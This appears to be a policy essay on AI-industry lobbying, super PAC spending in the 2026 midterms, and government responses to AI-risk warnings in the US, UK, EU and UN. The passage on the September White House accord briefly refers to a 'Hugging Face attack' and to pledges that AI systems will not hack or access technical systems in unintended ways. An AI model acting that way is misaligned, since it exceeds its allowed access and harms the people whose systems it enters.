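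Public testimony reaches a wider range of politicians. In June 2025 Jack Clark testified to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, and Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* found that committee members showed an awareness of AGI that would have been unthinkable a few months earlier. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi said of both American and Chinese AI that "it should not be released until we know it's safe". But a hearing about China can also persuade its audience that America must build AGI first.

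Resignations get attention because the person gives something up. Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic in September led to national television coverage. In a PBS interview carried by TPT, the reporter Amrith Ramkumar said that Coxon's warning stood out because he was leaving the industry and so no longer had "skin in the game". Common Dreams reported that critics attacked Congress the following day for its inaction. A resignation is good evidence that someone is sincere but weak evidence that he is right, since colleagues who had the same information stayed.

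Funded fellowships are a less visible way to influence policy. The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays specialists in AI and other technologies to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. In 2023 Politico reported that much of its money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism. Critics said the fellows would draw Congress towards speculative catastrophes and away from present harms. Horizon denied promoting particular policies. Congress needs more technical expertise, but a foundation that pays for the experts has some say in which expertise lawmakers hear. Nobody has shown that a fellow changed a particular bill.

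### A movement built on other complaints

In the first week of December, a group called Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier AI development, according to AP. The group modeled it on the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, argues that a pause would give a slow-moving Congress time to write good laws. The group had already called a national walkout for 20 October. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists partners including Public Citizen, National Nurses United and the climate group Sunrise Movement.

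Few of these organisations formed because of the Singularity. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* proposes to recruit people who are angry about data centres, electricity bills, layoffs and what AI is doing to their children, and to unite them behind three demands, "a say, a stake, and a slowdown". This coalition would be much larger than one built on fear of extinction, but it would also be easier to split, because a politician could satisfy many of its members with cheaper electricity and fewer data centres while leaving AI research alone.

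The plan is also slow. It aims for a new president and Congress to act in 2029 and for binding rules by January 2030. If Daniel Kokotajlo is right about 2027, those rules would come more than two years too late. The nuclear freeze campaign is also only a partly encouraging model. It drew enormous crowds, and the House passed a non-binding freeze resolution in 1983, but the United States never froze its arsenal. The campaign may still have helped push Ronald Reagan towards later arms talks.

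### What the companies spend on lobbyists

Federal law requires companies to report their lobbying spending each quarter. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the investigative arm of the Washington watchdog POGO, examined the filings for July to September 2026. It found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million combined, 23 per cent more than in the previous quarter and 61 per cent more than a year earlier.

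Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports a total of $7.5 million, but its figures for Nvidia ($2.15 million), Anthropic ($2.11 million) and OpenAI ($1.53 million) add up to only $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the difference to the companies' accounting methods. Different methods would make the companies hard to compare, but wouldn't explain why the same three filings produce two totals. With either total, all three companies set lobbying records.

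They are still not the biggest spenders. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, slightly more than the three filings combined (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). In the second quarter, Google had spent $3.57 million and Microsoft $2.69 million, compared with OpenAI's $1.2 million (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*). Many other firms also lobby on AI. A Public Citizen report found that more than one in four federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2025 (described in Moore, 2026, *AI Boom on K Street*). Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026) puts lobbyists' income from AI work that year at almost $130 million.

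Much of this lobbying does not concern superintelligence. According to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*, Anthropic's topics included children's safety online, chip exports, who pays for data centres' electricity, and an order by Donald Trump that renames AI "superintelligence". OpenAI's included copyright, cybersecurity tests for frontier models, safety oversight, and protection from competition law when companies share information. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that a lobbying filing doesn't show whether a company supported or opposed each part of a bill, or whether it got what it wanted.

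Some companies want more oversight, and one has put tens of millions of dollars into a group that campaigns for it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action was therefore exaggerating when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability".

### Two election funds

Most of the political money goes through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, wants light national rules that override state laws. Public First started a few months later to oppose it. Both have separate arms for Democrats and Republicans.

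| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, $50 million; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Anthropic, at least $40 million to the affiliated Public First Action; Dario Amodei, $1 million |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | About $8 million against him | About $15 million for him |
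| Candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two results outstanding | 10 of 17 |

The donor figures come from Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026), except Amodei's, which comes from Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). The other figures come from a Bloomberg report, NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. A tracker cited in Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) counted $79 million across 68 congressional seats, compared with the combined total of $117 million. The larger total may include spending that was not tied to a particular seat.

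Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit that received its money from spending it on elections. The condition formally keeps Anthropic out of campaigns but has limited practical effect, because a group that can pay for its other work with restricted money has more unrestricted money left for elections. Public First Action also announced a $15 million project to win conservatives over to AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

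The two networks fought hardest over Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier AI companies. He lost the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in June, although his supporters had outspent Leading the Future by almost two to one. The industry's money defeated him, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In response to the industry's spending, a third group, Guardrails Alliance, formed that month to oppose candidates the industry supported.

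### Did the election money work?

Many of Leading the Future's 41 wins were in seats its candidates would have won anyway. Sledge calculated shortly before the vote that only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. In one such race, two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024.

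A national swing to the Democrats explains Graham's result better than a backlash against the industry's support for him. Stan cites a Fortune tally of the closest races in which most of the Republicans backed by either network lost, including those whom Public First supported. If AI policy had decided these races, the Republicans backed by one network should have done differently from those backed by the other.

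Voters did care about AI. An NBC exit poll found that two-thirds thought it would do society more harm than good, and voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* reports that several Democrats who defeated Republicans had campaigned on unease about data centres. This is evidence that the cause is popular, but not that voters believe in an intelligence explosion, since someone may oppose a data centre because of noise or electricity prices. An exit poll also cannot show how many votes the issue changed.

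Electing a candidate doesn't guarantee that donors get the policy they want. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who became Florida's governor-elect and came out in favour of the state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the group's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

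The money may still have bought access, which matters most to people who want to stop a bill. A bill has to pass both chambers and avoid a veto, and most bills also need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, the practice of blocking a vote by prolonging debate. Opponents only have to stop it at one of those stages. Leading the Future can therefore lose many elections and still get much of what it wants, while Public First needs more than a majority.

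### The Brockman case

OpenAI has repeatedly called for federal safety rules, and Reuters reports that its president, Greg Brockman, signed September's White House accord on its behalf. He and his wife, Anna, had given $25 million to Leading the Future, which opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development".

Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance accused industry leaders of giving "lip service to regulation" because they know what the public thinks, while funding a super PAC to defeat candidates who support regulation. Reuters also points to a financial motive, since safety requirements could delay new models and reduce profits as OpenAI prepares to sell shares to the public.

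OpenAI said the Brockmans gave the money in a personal capacity. Brockman's spokesperson declined to comment on the donations, but Brockman had written in 2025 that being pro-AI "does not mean being anti-regulation". Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, did not address the donation but told Reuters that the group wants lawmakers who will advance a "strong, responsible national regulatory AI framework".

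The two positions are compatible if OpenAI wants one moderate federal law that replaces stricter state ones. Andy Barr, a Republican whom Leading the Future supported for the Senate in Kentucky, favours a federal law to block state rules, and other candidates it funded oppose "heavy-handed" regulation. Neither view excludes all federal rules. But attacking Bores is harder to reconcile with support for strong rules of any kind, because his law was meant to make frontier companies document and manage severe risks.

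Although the gift was described as personal, it could still have served OpenAI's interests, since a rule that hurt the company would presumably hurt its president too. OpenAI's staff seem to have seen it that way. According to NDTV Profit, Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million after massive pushback from employees over the Bores race. This is a rare case of a political decision that can be traced to pressure from people inside an AI company.

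### London, Brussels and the UN

The British government responded to the warnings of 2023 faster than most governments. That May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, and the official account mentioned existential threats. By November he had hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park and set up the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, which tests leading models. The warnings probably contributed to these decisions, given the timing and the government's own wording. The institute is probably the most useful result of the warnings in any country, though it has no power to block a model.

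ControlAI, a campaign group, has since lobbied British legislators by briefing them individually and helping constituents write to them. By December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties had supported its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. Labour had promised such rules in its 2024 manifesto, but the government had still not introduced a bill. The campaign had evidently not persuaded it to give parliamentary time to a law that might drive investment elsewhere.

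In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a conference on the EU budget that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected this in 2026. Dozens of scientists asked her to retract the claim. Documents that the Commission released on request showed that it had based the claim partly on statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia, which the scientists called marketing.

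This is the clearest case of an industry forecast becoming an official one without independent checking. Company leaders had already made the forecast in public, so they didn't have to lobby for it. The forecast did not lead to caution. That November the Commission proposed delaying parts of the EU's AI Act, after businesses had long complained that the rules were too burdensome. An official who believes human-level AI is close may conclude that Europe needs to catch up.

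The UN Security Council first discussed AI in July 2023, when Jack Clark was among the speakers. Altman and Amodei briefed it in September 2026. The speakers' higher rank shows that the subject has gained importance, but the council cannot impose anything on companies in the United States or China without the consent of both governments, because each has a veto. A briefing can put a danger on record and perhaps make talks between the two countries easier, and any limits would have to come from those talks.

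### What moved Washington

The voluntary accord of 29 September followed two months of alarm about the Hugging Face attack. Infobae reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI promised internal controls, board supervision and outside audits. They also agreed to ensure that their systems don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". AP reports that Altman signed for OpenAI, while Reuters names Brockman. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

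The attack explains why the White House needed to respond. Lobbying may explain why it chose a voluntary accord, but Trump had already opposed restrictions, so he may not have needed persuading. For people who want pacing, the accord's main value is that outside auditors will get some access, though a company that gives them too little faces no penalty.

SBS reports that the attack also revived talks in the Senate. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs its Commerce Committee, was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican leader John Thune on a bill about catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats. According to Semafor, AI companies and advocacy groups commented on the draft before the public had seen it, so lobbyists could directly influence what the bill would cover. A bill limited to biological and nuclear threats would not cover recursive self-improvement.

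The talks had not produced a law by December. Cruz had said in September that it was still unclear whether the two parties could agree. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) found that OpenAI was the most supportive of the committee's negotiations, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared the talks would let the industry police itself.

In November, House members from both parties launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has two Democrats and a Republican as chairs and more than two dozen members. Lau and colleagues report that it plans to help write bills and to find out quickly what went wrong when an AI system malfunctions. The plan to investigate malfunctions suggests that the founders had recent incidents in mind. A caucus has no formal power over legislation, but it gives campaigners a group of sympathetic members to approach.

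An unrelated scandal did more than lobbying had to advance one of Amodei's demands, tighter controls on chip exports. Nvidia's Jensen Huang resigned in November after acknowledging an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. He got his job back eleven days later, after Trump pressed Nvidia's board. The scandal strengthened a campaign in both parties to put the controls into the annual defence bill. Anthropic had lobbied on one of the proposals involved.

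### The Congress of 2027

From January the Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for the Republicans, and 56 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat agrees, they will need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a Trump veto, they would need eleven Republican senators and about 31 more votes in the House. A strict law could therefore pass only with considerable Republican support or Trump's consent. A narrow one on incident reports or audits has a better chance.

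Democrats also disagree about who should be in charge of AI. A special House committee could handle the subject as a whole, but some incoming chairs are lobbying against it to protect their own committees' powers. AP reports that lawmakers have not agreed on whether federal rules should override state rules. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggests that Democrats build on the White House's March framework, though it contains little about the dangers that worry believers most.

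Nat Purser, whose institute supports mandatory audits, told AP that she was more optimistic than a year earlier because the public was paying attention and states were passing their own laws. States may well act before the federal government, since Democrats gained six governorships in November and took full control of six more state governments. Each new state law would give companies a stronger reason to want a single federal standard, and Democrats could ask for stricter safety rules in exchange for one.

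### Is it regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture happens when rules end up serving the industry they were supposed to restrain. Some critics say the leading AI companies seek this through strict rules that small rivals can't afford to follow, while others say they seek it through weak rules that will keep stricter ones away. The companies' actions on particular laws are better evidence of what they want than their general calls for regulation.

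| Rule | Companies in favour | Companies against, or seeking weaker terms |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, negotiated in 2022 and 2023 | None without changes | OpenAI argued that general-purpose models should not automatically count as high-risk |
| California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024 | Anthropic, with reservations after changes | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz |
| California's SB 53, passed in 2025 | Anthropic | OpenAI wanted the state to accept compliance with federal or European rules |
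| Federal limits on state AI laws | OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz | Anthropic |
| Senate Commerce Committee talks, September 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |

This record is evidence against the idea that leading companies want strict rules to keep out small rivals. Most of them opposed SB 1047, the strictest of the American bills discussed here, which applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million. A start-up with a cheap model would have escaped the main requirements of both bills.

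The claim that companies lobby for weak rules fits OpenAI better. In May 2023 Altman proposed a licensing agency to the Senate. Two years later he told another Senate committee that making companies get approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous". OpenAI has since returned to asking for federal rules and supported the negotiations that its critics considered too soft. Its leaders may have sincerely changed their minds, but the company has supported regulation in general more readily than most of the laws that would have bound it.

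Anthropic has supported stricter rules than its rivals have, including some that would cost it money, but it has less to lose from them than it might seem. A law requiring companies to publish safety plans adds little work for a company that already publishes them, and export controls on chips hold back its Chinese competitors. A rule can still be good if it suits the company that proposes it. Anthropic's support for strict rules will face a harder test if Congress considers a mandatory wait longer than the 14 days the company has imposed on itself, or gives a regulator the power to block one of its models.

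OpenAI's request for protection from competition law raises the same difficulty. Companies may need that protection to share information about dangerous failures or to agree on a slower pace of development, but they could also use it to act as a cartel. Congress could limit the protection to safety work, require a regulator to attend the meetings and make the companies publish their agreements.
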